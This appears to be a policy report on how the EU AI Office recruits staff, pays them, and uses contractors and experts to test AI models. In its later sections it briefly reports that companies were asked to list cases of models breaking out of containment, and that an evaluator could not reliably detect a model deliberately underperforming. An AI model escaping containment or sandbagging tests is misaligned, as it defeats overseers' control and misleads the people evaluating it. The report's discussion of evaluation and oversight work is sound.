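The AI Office has nevertheless hired people who had good alternatives. Its safety unit recruited Jan Brauner from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute. These hires show that some strong candidates will accept the terms, but they give little indication of how many others turned the AI Office down. At least two of the AI Office's staff moved to the UK institute during 2025.

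The pay is good compared with ordinary European salaries. Average full-time pay in the EU was €41,500 before tax in 2025, according to Eurostat figures reported in The Brussels Times' *EU wages rise 4.3%, but sharp pay gaps persist across borders* (2026). The junior specialist in the worked example takes home about €50,000 a year after tax. Transformer also considered the AI Office's advertised salaries decent by academic standards. National averages range from €16,200 in Bulgaria to €73,500 in Denmark and €85,600 in Luxembourg, so a Bulgarian researcher who moves to Brussels might triple their salary, while a Danish one might gain very little.

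The search for a Lead Scientific Adviser is harder to interpret. Applications closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn, although it paid more than three times as much as a specialist's job. Low pay could explain this, since someone with 15 years' experience in machine learning could earn far more at an AI company. But requiring that much experience rules out many of the people who know the newest models best, and the Commission may have lost others through its slow procedures.

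The UK institute's record also suggests that a government need not match the companies' pay. It hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI on packages that are small by those companies' standards. Some people will give up much of their income to do work they consider important or to have a say in how governments handle AI. How much they will give up varies, so the UK institute's freedom to adjust an offer is useful.

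From what is known, pay is probably the main obstacle for experienced staff at AI companies, who would lose most of their income by joining the AI Office. Pay is less of an obstacle for academics and people early in their careers, many of whom would earn more at the AI Office than they do now. A one-year first contract or a wait of several months may deter them more. EU citizenship rules exclude other candidates at any salary. The best evidence would be a count of candidates who declined an offer, with their reasons, but the Commission does not appear to have published one.

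### Legal ways to pay more

The AI Office could hire specialists as temporary agents, who work on fixed-term contracts and, unlike contract agents, are paid on the same scale as officials. *Remuneration* (2025), a pay sheet from the EU's fusion energy agency, Fusion for Energy, lists a basic salary of €7,876 a month at grade AD7 and €10,083 at AD9. Moving from contract grade 14 to AD9 would double the basic pay of a specialist with ten years' experience.

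The top of the contract agents' pay scale overlaps only with the bottom of the officials' scale. euemployment.eu's *Comparison of Salaries in EU institutions by contract type* finds that the top contract grades, 16 to 18, pay about as much as AD5 to AD7. AD5 is the usual entry grade for graduates who become officials and starts at €6,153. A contract agent with 17 years' experience starts only about €300 above a newly recruited official.

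At senior grades, the officials' scale compares well with pay in other governments. AD13 starts at about €198,000 a year in basic pay. The UK's Cabinet Office recently offered up to £163,000 (about €186,000) for a director of AI innovation, according to Dunton's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*. EU pay is therefore not especially low in itself. The problem is that the AI Office hires its specialists on the lower-paid of the two scales.

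It does so mainly because of the budget. Temporary agents of this kind need posts in the establishment plan, which Digital Europe money cannot pay for. Based on the Commission's planning averages, 20 such temporary agents would cost about €3.8 million a year, compared with €2 million for 20 contract agents.

A special adviser is the exception to the ban on bargaining. The Commission can agree the pay directly with the person for a renewable term of up to two years, and the adviser may keep another job. In July 2025 the Commission appointed Catherine Day, its former secretary-general, as a special adviser to chair a group on the future of its civil service, as Agence Europe's *Catherine Day to chair think tank on future of civil service* (2025) reported. This route could suit a well-known professor who advises on a few difficult evaluations, but it suits a testing team much less well because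 the members need to work together every day. An adviser who also works for an AI company could not properly judge that company's model or its competitors' models.

The AI Office can also avoid the limits of its pay scale by using specialists it does not employ. A contractor sets its own employees' salaries and charges the Commission a fee. A seconded expert usually stays on the home employer's payroll. Both arrangements can bring in people the AI Office could not afford to employ, but it still needs its own staff who can check a contractor's work.

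### Proposals for reform

The Commission is reviewing its whole organisation and could use the review to change how it pays specialists. Day's group delivered its final report, with nine recommendations, on 26 October 2026. The Commission expects Piotr Serafin, the commissioner responsible for its budget and staff, to present the review's own conclusions by the end of the year.

Accounts of the group's report do not mention higher pay for technical specialists. Europa Press' *Reducir agencias, abrir a externos altos cargos y más IA* (2026) lists opening senior posts to outsiders among the proposals. That could bring in more candidates for posts like the head of the AI Safety unit, but it would not change contract agents' pay. EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026) reports that the group wants a Chief AI Officer for the Commission and an AI officer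 in each department, with their responsibilities settled by mid-2027. These officers would oversee the Commission's own use of AI, not test companies' models, and the Commission might compete with the AI Office for some of the same candidates when filling these roles.

The group also limited itself to what the existing Staff Regulations allow. According to Encompass' *Reforming the European Commission’s civil service as a case of institutional adaptation*, the group recommended improving the present mix of permanent and temporary staff. A talent allowance like the UK institute's would almost certainly require an amendment to those regulations, which the Parliament and the member states' governments would have to approve.

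The UK government is moving faster. Dunton reports that the Cabinet Office's new director will help "deploy pay, contractual and talent frameworks at pace" so that the civil service can attract and keep people with frontier AI skills. If that works, other parts of the UK government could also be free to pay selected people well, as its AI institute already is.

Union Syndicale told its members in July that the EU might reform its Staff Regulations alongside the negotiations on the 2028–2034 budget, and warned that staff are the first to bear the cost when budgets shrink. The last major amendment, in 2014, came with a 5% staff cut and a salary freeze, and it increased the hiring of temporary staff. A government that wanted higher pay for AI specialists would have to argue for it in negotiations where others may be asking for savings.

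## Who may apply to the AI Office, and how they are selected

Only EU citizens can apply for the AI Office's specialist jobs, whatever their qualifications. In the July 2026 recruitment call, the European Commission set the same basic conditions for all four job profiles. Applicants must:

- be citizens of an EU member state, with full rights as citizens
- know one official EU language thoroughly and a second well enough to do the job
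- have the education that their profile requires
- have met any military service obligations
- provide character references
- pass the EU's standard tests for contract staff, although registering is enough when they apply

The citizenship condition excludes British, Swiss, American and Indian specialists, even those who have worked in the EU for years. EU citizens living elsewhere, such as a Polish engineer in San Francisco, can apply. The UK institute, by contrast, accepts nearly all nationalities for many of its technical jobs.

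The language condition probably excludes few people. English is still an official EU language, so a German or Italian researcher who publishes in English already knows two. The condition is harder to meet for EU citizens who grew up speaking English and never learned another language well, such as some Irish candidates.

The Commission has made the education requirements for technology specialists less specific since its first call. In March 2024 it wanted a master's degree in computing, engineering or a similar subject and at least a year of technical experience, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*. The 2026 call specifies no subject, level of degree or minimum experience for this profile, while legal officers need either a master's in law and two years' relevant experience or a bachelor's and three. Technology specialists still need a degree in practice,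 because the EU's employment rules require at least three years of completed university study for Function Group IV, or equivalent professional training where the job justifies it. But an engineer with a bachelor's degree and a good record of building evaluations can now apply.

### The exception to the citizenship rule

The EU can make exceptions to the citizenship rule. Under Article 12 of the Conditions of Employment of Other Servants, which cover staff who are not officials, a temporary agent must be a citizen of an EU member state, but the authority that signs the contracts can allow exceptions. Article 28 of the Staff Regulations allows a similar exception for officials, and Article 82 of the Conditions of Employment allows one for contract agents such as the AI Office's technology specialists.

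The articles do not list what justifies an exception. According to Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, the Commission says institutions may employ people from outside the EU, under certain conditions, "based on the needs of the service". An AI tester with rare skills would seem to fit that description easily. But when the Commission used the exception for a prominent post in 2023, the appointment fell through within eight days.

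The post was chief economist in the department that enforces EU competition law. The fullest chronology is *The procedure for appointing DG COMP's Chief Economist* (2023) by Renouveau et Démocratie, an EU staff union that opposed the appointment. When the Commission opened the search in March 2023, it waived the citizenship condition for this post for the first time. Eleven people applied. Four met the eligibility criteria, and three of those were EU citizens. The Commission chose the fourth, Fiona Scott Morton, an American professor of economics at Yale. On 11 July, the Commission announced in *Appointment of new Chief Competition Economist* (2023) that she would start on 1 September.

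Critics objected to her nationality and to her past consulting work for companies that the department polices, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Six organisations had already protested in May, after the press named her as the likely choice. On 14 July the leaders of four political groups in the European Parliament asked the Commission to reopen the search. Members of the Parliament found it hard to believe that none of the EU's 450 million citizens was qualified. They also pointed out that the United States could not give her the security clearance needed for confidential EU documents. French President Emmanuel Macron said the choice implied that the EU had no researchers of her calibre, according to Euronews' *Scott Morton, an American economist, withdraws* (2023).

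Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner, told the Parliament that the post needed a rare specialist and that it would have been wrong to deprive Europeans of the best possible advice. She added that the chief economist advises but does not decide cases, and that Scott Morton would not necessarily need a clearance. *The unjustified campaign against the nomination of Fiona Scott Morton*, a commentary from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, defended the nomination. But five commissioners reportedly asked for the appointment to be reassessed, and Scott Morton withdrew on 19 July. According to the Associated Press (2023), she wrote that the department needed the EU's full backing.

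The objections were mainly political, and the Commission had made the formal decision the exception requires. It is hard to know whether an American without corporate clients would have withstood the same campaign. Renouveau et Démocratie would still have objected, because it thinks the EU civil service should not recruit worldwide like a multinational company.

Scott Morton's case is a discouraging precedent for the AI Office. An American who had tested models at OpenAI or Anthropic would face both objections that she faced. A British biologist from the UK institute would face only the one about nationality, and a junior post would attract much less attention. The Commission could probably hire that biologist, but it would have to waive the nationality condition before advertising the post, as it did in 2023, because otherwise foreigners would have no reason to apply.

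It has not done this in its main searches for technical staff. The calls of March 2024 and July 2026 both required citizenship, as did the late 2024 search for a Lead Scientific Adviser. Kroet reported in 2025 that the Commission "would prefer" a European as adviser, but the Croatian version of the vacancy notice, the European Commission's *Objava slobodnog radnog mjesta glavnog znanstvenog savjetnika* (2024), makes citizenship a formal condition that candidates had to meet by the deadline. Foreigners can still advise the Office from outside. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, a list of the independent experts who advise it, includes a researcher from Egypt.

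### The wish for a balance of nationalities

Transformer reported in autumn 2025 that the AI Office was also under pressure to balance all 27 EU nationalities, and that this had slowed hiring and narrowed the choice of candidates. The evidence for this is much weaker than for the citizenship rule. András Baneth, the consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that he did not think there was a hard requirement. His informed guess was that an unspoken political wish for diverse perspectives was "much more likely".

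The written rules support Baneth. Under the Conditions of Employment, institutions are to recruit temporary staff on "the broadest possible geographical basis", and in the adviser's vacancy notice the Commission encouraged applications that would improve gender equality and geographical balance. These are aims, and neither sets a quota or makes a candidate's country a selection criterion.

An informal preference for a balance of nationalities could still matter in a small team. If the 36 people who worked in the AI Safety unit in July 2026 were spread evenly across the member states, each country would have one or two, including Germany, which has thousands of AI researchers. Managers who aimed for something close to an even spread would have to pass over good candidates from large countries. But there is no known case of the AI Office rejecting or delaying a specialist for this reason, and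 the Commission has not published the nationalities of the Office's staff.

### From the application form to the first day

The March 2024 call for technology specialists is the best guide to how long the procedure takes. The University of Groningen's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office* (2024), which announced the call, appeared on 14 March, 13 days before the application deadline.

An engineer applying to the AI Office had to fill in its expression of interest form and also register in CAST Permanent, an always-open database for contract staff run by EPSO, the EU's central recruitment office. The registration had to include at least one profile for Function Group IV. The Commission selects only people in that database, so it would not consider the skills of a candidate who overlooked the registration.

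After registering, candidates wait to be invited to a test or interview. When a post becomes vacant, DG CONNECT searches the expressions of interest for the "best matches" and may invite those people to the tests, an interview or both. EPSO warns that CAST attracts many applications and that departments shortlist only the candidates who fit their needs.

The tests are computer-based, multiple-choice reasoning tests, with results after about two to three weeks. Other EU contract staff take the same kind of test, so it measures little of a candidate's ability to evaluate an AI model. An engineer who fails must wait four months before a department can invite them again at the same level or a higher one, and according to EPSO, no department is obliged to do so. By then the job may be filled. For a specialist with other offers, failing these tests is probably the most frustrating way to be eliminated,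 because they have so little to do with the work.

Candidates who pass go on to an interview or to further tests set by the recruiting department, where the AI Office can examine their technical skill. The Commission does not have to make an offer, even to a candidate who does well.

The Commission must then check for conflicts of interest. Under Article 11 of the Staff Regulations, candidates declare any actual or potential conflict on a form, and the Commission can take them off the matters concerned. Under Article 11a, staff may not keep a financial interest in a company under the institution's authority if that interest could impair their independence. An engineer with a large shareholding in an AI company would probably have to sell it. Both articles were written for officials but apply to contract agents by analogy.

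In March 2024 the Commission planned to hold interviews in late spring and thought the first hires might start in the autumn. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu expected interviews to continue into the autumn, which proved more realistic. On 12 December, eight and a half months after the application deadline, the Commission described the March calls as "currently undergoing recruitment". Some successful applicants may have started by then. The shortest wait would have been about six months if the Commission kept to its plan, and the longest more than eight and a half.

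| Stage | March 2024 call | July 2026 call |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 27 March 2024 | 8 September 2026 |
| Tests and interviews | Interviews planned from late spring 2024 | When a suitable post becomes vacant |
| Start | Planned from autumn 2024 | As posts open during 2027 |
| Known progress | Recruitment still under way on 12 December 2024 | None reported by early December 2026 |

Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while their applications were in progress, but he did not say how many. The Commission has not published how many people applied in 2024 or how many failed the tests. The only known result is the 27 technology specialists from that year's two rounds.

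The procedure has hardly changed since then. The 2026 call describes the database search, the tests and the interviews in almost the same words, and repeats a mistaken reference to people who want to work for DG CONNECT's "Platforms directorate". The wait could be longer this time, because the posts will open only during 2027. A person who applied on the last day would wait almost four months for the earliest post and nearly sixteen for the latest. Advertising early gives the Office a list of candidates to call on as soon as a post is funded, but the best candidates are the most likely to have taken other jobs by then.

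### A limit of six years

The Commission hires technology specialists, whose job includes testing the most advanced AI models, as "contract staff for auxiliary tasks", a category in Article 3b of the Conditions of Employment. Under this category, the first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six years.

If the first recruits from the 2024 call started that autumn, their six years will end in autumn 2030. The think tanks that wrote to the Commission want 160 staff by the same year. To reach that number, the Office would have to replace its most experienced testers while it was still growing.

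Hiring these people as temporary agents would not let the Office keep them much longer. In the adviser's vacancy notice, the Commission refers to a general limit of seven years of fixed-term employment in any twelve-year period. Someone who had already spent six years as a contract agent would apparently have one left. To stay indefinitely, they would have to pass a competition for officials, and the Office would need a permanent post for them.

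Article 16 of the Staff Regulations can restrict people who plan to return to industry. For two years after leaving, former officials must inform the institution before they take a new job. If the job relates to their work in their last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution may forbid it or set conditions. If the institution does not reply within 30 working days, the job counts as approved. Contract agents have comparable duties. The Commission would have an obvious reason to restrict a tester who had seen the weights of a model made by the new employer's competitor, but it is too early to know how strictly it will treat such cases.

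Regular turnover has some advantages in a field that changes this quickly, because new recruits bring recent experience from companies and universities. But the Office could get that benefit without a fixed limit, since staff can leave at any time and the limit affects only those who would have stayed.

### Brussels and Europe's AI specialists

All the jobs in the 2026 call are in Brussels. Article 20 of the Staff Regulations requires staff to live where they work, or close enough to do the job properly. A specialist could commute from Antwerp or Ghent, but could hardly work remotely from Munich on a permanent basis. Experts on loan to the Office also have to move. The European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2024) offered a one-year secondment in the regulation and compliance unit in Brussels.

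Most of Europe's AI specialists live outside Europe. In *Talent in, Talent out*, written for the think tank Interface, Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni (2026) mapped more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals worldwide, using data largely from online professional profiles. They counted AI researchers and engineers, who develop, apply or study deep learning and similar techniques, separately from ordinary software and data staff.

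Germany has more than 17,000 of these researchers and engineers, including over 3,000 in Munich and 2,850 in Berlin. Amsterdam has 2.46 for every 1,000 inhabitants, compared with 3.34 in San Francisco. Munich, Berlin and Amsterdam are the only EU cities among the world's 25 largest centres of AI professionals, a list that excludes Paris, Milan, Dublin and Brussels.

By these figures, the AI Office needs only a small share of Europe's specialists. If all 40 posts expected for 2027 went to technical staff, there would be fewer than one post for every 400 AI researchers and engineers in Germany alone. But Siddhi Pal, one of the researchers behind the figures, told Transformer in autumn 2025 that the pool of AI experts with European nationality was "very small".

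The two statements can both be true, because the 17,000 include people who use deep learning for any purpose, from medical images to online shopping. Few of them will have tested a model for biological risks or tried to break its safeguards. Pal and colleagues also infer people's countries of origin from where they studied. An Indian engineer with a degree from Munich counts as German-trained, but cannot apply to the AI Office without EU citizenship. The number of EU citizens with the right experience could therefore be a small fraction of the 17,000, and nobody appears to have counted them.

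Emigration shrinks the pool of candidates within Europe, especially senior ones. *Where is Europe's AI workforce coming from* (2024), by the think tank Interface, traced the movement of AI workers into and out of Europe. Euronews (2026) cited its finding that European countries were losing significant talent to the United States, and Germany was among those sending many people abroad. Euronews also reported that Europe has about 30% more AI professionals per head than the United States, but a substantial net outflow of senior ones, who could lead difficult evaluations.

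Pal and colleagues found that more AI workers now move from the United States to Europe than the reverse, for the first time in years, and they suggest that changes to American visa rules may be part of the reason. The share of all American workers who changed jobs and moved abroad also rose, from just under 3% in 2021 to nearly 6% in 2025. These results are consistent with the earlier findings, since senior people could still be leaving Europe even if the total flow has reversed.

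How much the AI Office gains from researchers moving to Europe depends on their citizenship. A Dutch researcher returning from California can apply, but an American colleague making the same move cannot. Europeans who stay abroad are also eligible, so the Office's recruiters could benefit from looking in London and San Francisco as well as Munich. The Office found its first Lead Scientific Adviser at a British university.

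### Two years without a scientific adviser

The AI Office began work in June 2024 without a head of its AI Safety unit or a Lead Scientific Adviser. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reported on 17 June that the Commission had named a director and all the other heads of unit. An internal source did not expect an announcement on the two vacant posts until the summer. The head of the safety unit arrived 18 months later and the adviser after about two years.

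The Commission had filled other top posts from within. The Office's new director, Lucilla Sioli, had previously run the Commission's directorate for AI and digital industry, and Kilian Gross, who had coordinated AI policy in DG CONNECT, became head of the regulation unit. Some members of the Parliament had hoped for an outsider. In April, Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss (2024) asked in *Selection procedure for and profile of the director* how the Commission would choose the director, and argued that the person should be an international expert with a proven record.

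The Commission also began its search for the scientific adviser among its own staff, MLex reported in *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. This was harder to defend than choosing a director internally, because the job required a leading AI scientist, not an experienced administrator. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel of the think tank Centre for Future Generations thought it highly unlikely that the EU institutions already employed one. They pointed to the UK institute, which had hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies in under three months, and the US institute, which had recruited the well-known safety researcher Paul Christiano.

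Petropoulos and Reddel also worried about the effect on other recruitment. They expected the adviser to influence whom the Office hired, and thought good scientists would be reluctant to join without a respected scientist in charge.

The internal search for a lead scientific adviser found nobody suitable. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up*, reported on 25 October that the Commission would now consider outsiders, and that "internal political dynamics" had held up the post at first. The part of the article open to non-subscribers does not explain these dynamics. The European Commission's *Lead Scientific Adviser for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) invited external applications from 15 November to 13 December. This disproved a suspicion, mentioned by Petropoulos and Reddel, that the Commission's own rules prevented it from recruiting a scientist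 from outside.

The Commission required 15 years of professional work after the degree, and a doctorate could count for no more than three of them. A researcher who had finished a doctorate in 2015 and worked in machine learning ever since would have had about 12 years at the deadline, three too few. The Commission also looked for a doctorate or equivalent, ten years in AI or a related field and a strong record of scientific publications.

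By contrast, experience in evaluating AI or assessing its risks was only an advantage, although the adviser was to concentrate on testing general-purpose models.

The selection had two stages. A committee checked the applications, interviewed the best candidates and proposed some of them for a final interview with DG CONNECT's director-general and a rapporteur, who was responsible for keeping the procedure fair. The successful candidate would get a four-year contract, extendable by two years. They had to hold, or be able to obtain, a security clearance from their own country.

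In May 2025 a senior official told Kroet that the selection was continuing and that the Office had received "dozens of applications". The delay was therefore not due to a lack of interest, but the figure does not show how many applicants met the criteria. In the Scott Morton case, only four out of eleven did. The Commission may also have made offers that candidates refused because of the pay, or its managers may have disagreed about whom to choose. The Commission has given no detailed public explanation. The failed internal search accounts for at most five months of the delay, so most of it remains unexplained.

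The AI Office had a head for its safety unit before it had a scientific adviser. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported the appointment on 19 December and described Delescluse as having two decades of experience in digital policy. That experience is useful for running a unit that has to work with lawyers and negotiate with companies, but because it was in policy, the lack of a scientific adviser mattered more.

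In summer 2026 the Office finally found an outside scientist, Alessandro Abate, to be its Lead Scientific Advisor. The University of Oxford announced this in *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, as the EU began to enforce key parts of the AI Act. Abate is Oxford's Professor of Verification and Control, and works on methods for checking and controlling systems that behave partly at random, including autonomous systems and AI. His work is close to the problem of establishing whether a model is safe, but testing large language models is a different speciality. The Commission lists him under Italy on its Scientific Panel, which suggests he met the citizenship condition while working outside the EU.

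Abate was appointed at about the time the AI Office gained the power to demand access to models. The companies' duties had applied since August 2025, however, and the Office had spent the year before enforcement preparing its methods without a scientific adviser. It had also recruited its first 27 technology specialists without the two people who would normally have had the most say in choosing the testers, because both senior posts were empty. Petropoulos and Reddel had feared that the vacancies would put candidates off, but some people with good alternatives joined anyway.

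## Outside contractors and experts at the AI Office

The AI Office uses contractors and outside experts as well as its own staff. Contractors have been working on tests for it since January 2026, and a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts has advised it since June. Two other EU bodies, the Joint Research Centre and the cybersecurity agency ENISA, also help it. None of them can fine an AI company or order it to hand over a model, because only the Commission has those powers.

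### The €9 million tender

In 2025 the Commission put much of the work of designing its tests out to tender, which means that it described what it wanted and invited organisations to bid. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a tender notice for technical assistance on AI safety, has six parts, called lots. Five of them deal with one type of risk each and ask for similar work. The contractor has to:

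- hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a model of the risk, scenarios and thresholds
- build new tests that are private to the Commission
- fit existing public tests into the same framework
- write a standard procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments
- carry out complex evaluations on request, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and uplift studies (which measure how much a model helps people do something)
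- brief the AI Office regularly on new models, incidents and testing techniques

The private tests are probably the most valuable item, because they are less likely than public ones to leak into a model's training data. The sixth lot covers all the risks and funds software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves.

The tender is worth €9,080,000 in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. BABL AI reported in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* that bids were due by 25 August 2025 and that the money comes from the Digital Europe programme. The amounts for each lot, which add up to the same total, come from SamuelK (2025), *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post by someone who helps organisations bid for EU contracts.

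The contractors for four of the six lots are publicly known. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, announced that it would work on sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford.

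The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) found three names in procurement records for work on loss of control: METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI agents; EquiStamp, a US company; and Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress. The newspaper does not give a lot number or explain whether the three bid together, but loss of control is the subject of the third lot. METR confirms on its website that it has a technical assistance contract with the AI Office on methods for assessing loss of control.

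| Lot | Value (€ million) | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN risks | 1.80 | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors |
| 2. Cyber offence | 2.00 | None |
| 3. Loss of control | 1.80 | Very probably METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | 1.20 | FAR.AI as a subcontractor, lead unknown |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | 1.20 | Technopolis Group, TNO, Algorithm Audit and others |
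| 6. Software for testing agents | 1.08 | None |
| Total | 9.08 | |

So the largest lot is one of the two with no publicly known contractor. FAR.AI and Technopolis both describe projects of about three years, and Technopolis gives the dates as January 2026 to the end of 2028.

Apart from Technopolis, most of the known contractors specialise in AI safety or in the risk they are testing for. They are exceptions to SamuelK's complaint that EU contracts on AI usually go to the same consultancies, which know the paperwork but little about the subject.

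### One lot from specification to test

The CBRN lot is the best documented. The Commission offered €1.8 million for the six tasks above. FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it had won the contract with a consortium. FAR.AI contributes safety research and red-teaming, SecureBio assesses biological threats, and SaferAI works on risk models. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for knowledge of CBRN threats, and EquiStamp for engineering the tests.

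The work begins with the workshops, where the consortium and the AI Office have to agree on scenarios, such as a novice using a chatbot to grow a virus, and on the level of ability at which a model becomes a serious concern. Without that threshold, the Office would have no agreed way to interpret the score it gets at the end.

SecureBio supplies or writes many of the biological tests. SecureBio (2026) says it will adapt existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and build new ones for scenarios that these do not cover. It will also have human experts take comparable tests, which is called baselining. For example, a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly is more worrying if practising virologists average 40% than if they average 90%.

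Finally, the consortium will build software that makes it easier to run the biological tests on new models in the same way each time. The AI Office could then run a finished test itself and ask the consortium for help only with the more complex evaluations.

Nobody has publicly reported a finished test from this lot, ten months after the consortium announced its win. This is weak evidence about progress, because the new tests are private to the Commission, which has good reason not to publicise them. The Virology Capabilities Test existed before the contract, so the Office may have been able to use it early on. But outsiders cannot currently check whether the €1.8 million has produced anything the Office uses.

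### The Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel advises the AI Office, but most of its members do not build or run tests for it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* limits the panel to 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. They also advise the national authorities that enforce other parts of the AI Act, so the Office has to share their time.

The Commission chose the panel's members through an open call. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required applicants to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, a record of scientific impact and expertise in at least one of eight areas, including model evaluation, cyber offence and measuring the computing power used in training. Applications closed on 14 September 2025, and the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*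 (2026) announced the appointments on 1 June 2026. The announcement came eight and a half months after the deadline, about as long as many applicants for the Office's own jobs waited in 2024.

The panel's nationality rules are looser than those for staff in that up to a fifth of its members, or 12 people, can come from anywhere in the world. The other 48 or more must be citizens of the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. The rules are stricter in that each of these 30 countries, whatever its size, should have at least one member and no more than three, provided that suitable candidates apply and the panel still covers the necessary subjects. For the AI Office's staff, a balance of nationalities is at most an informal aim.

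The Commission pays members only when it appoints them to carry out a task the AI Office has requested. For each task it can appoint one rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors, so all 60 members would be paid at once only if 20 tasks were under way. Neither the regulation nor the call sets a daily rate, and both refer to the Commission's general rules on paying experts. All members can claim travel expenses.

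The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office that a model may pose a systemic risk. Members can start work on an alert without a request, but they get no fee for it. An alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 members if all 60 seats are filled. It can lead the Commission to evaluate the model, but does not oblige the Commission to act.

The panel has little power to investigate a suspicion before it votes. To get information from a company, the rapporteur needs the support of a third of the members, and the AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the Office agrees, the Commission requests the information, and only the rapporteur and contributors may see it. The other members may have to vote on an alert without seeing the confidential evidence.

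The panel has so far helped the AI Office mainly with its first enforcement case. The panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, on 9 October 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members then contributed questions to the requests for information that the Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to list every case in which a model had broken out of containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed as a result.

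On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time. Members discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, CBRN risks and loss of control. Almost six months after its appointment, the panel was still defining most of its work, and it is not known to have issued an alert. But it can contribute quickly when the Office has a specific request, as it did with the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

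### Outside experts who evaluate a model

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. These experts work under the Commission's own right of access. But a contract to design tests or a seat on the Scientific Panel does not give anyone the right to see a company's unreleased model.

When METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it had only limited access and acknowledged that its set-up could not deal reliably with a model that deliberately underperformed. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, cited the case to support broad access for the Commission's evaluators.

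In its rules of July 2026, the European Commission gave itself three ways to choose these experts:

- It can publish a call, keep a standing list of people who qualify, and pick from that list later without another selection.
- It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly.
- It can use public procurement, as it did for the tender.

Appointing a panel member is probably the fastest option for a small evaluation, because the Commission has already checked that person's qualifications. It must still check whether the appointment would affect any task the member is doing for the panel. Procurement is better for an evaluation that needs a whole team. The rules refer to an expert's ownership, management and personnel, so an "expert" can evidently be an organisation.

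Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether they can keep sensitive information secure. It must also consider the expert's ties to AI companies, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months, and require a declaration of interests. The company whose model is under evaluation can object to the choice but cannot veto it.

The rules are less specific about skill. Uuk had asked for criteria such as experience in evaluating general-purpose models and in red-teaming, but the final regulation leaves the selection criteria to each call. The Commission can therefore choose a chemist who has never tested a model, which may be sensible if that chemist works with engineers who have.

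As of early December 2026, the Commission is not known to have appointed anyone under Article 92.

### The Joint Research Centre and ENISA

The AI Office can also turn to scientists who already work for the EU at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service. The JRC and the AI Office together provide the Scientific Panel's secretariat, which checks panel members for conflicts of interest and handles requests from national authorities. The JRC's European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, set up to study the algorithms of large online platforms, is represented on the AI Board, according to the European Commission.

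JRC scientists also do research with the Office's testers. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, which appeared in *Science* in 2026, grew out of a workshop that the Office held in April 2025. The European Commission lists nine people from the AI Office and two from the JRC among the paper's authors.

The Office can work with the JRC without a tender, and what the scientists learn stays within the Commission. But the JRC serves many other departments, and there are no published figures on how many of its researchers can test general-purpose models. Their joint paper and shared secretariat are evidence that the Office and the JRC cooperate, but not that the JRC provides a second testing team.

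ENISA's help is limited to cybersecurity. Besides supporting DG CONNECT, it has a permanent seat on the Advisory Forum, a separate body that advises on the AI Act, according to era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, according to Pisonero Hernández. At the time, before August 2026, the Commission could not yet compel a company to provide access. The offer suggests that a company may voluntarily give a specialist agency access to a sensitive model, but the agency then depends on the company's terms.

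### Buying expertise or employing it

The Commission could have employed about 30 contract agents for three years for the price of the tender, based on its planning average of €101,000 a year each. That would have been a large increase for the AI Safety unit, which had 36 people in July 2026. The Commission is also hiring in addition to the tender, with about 40 contract-agent posts expected in 2027 under the call published by EPSO.

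Contractors seem to be only slightly faster than recruits. Technopolis held its first project meeting in January 2026, between four and five months after bids closed. The AI Office's first recruits from the March 2024 call could start after about six months at the earliest. The main advantage of a contract is that it brings in a whole team at once, while recruitment fills one post at a time. A team that has already worked together can also start on the first test sooner.

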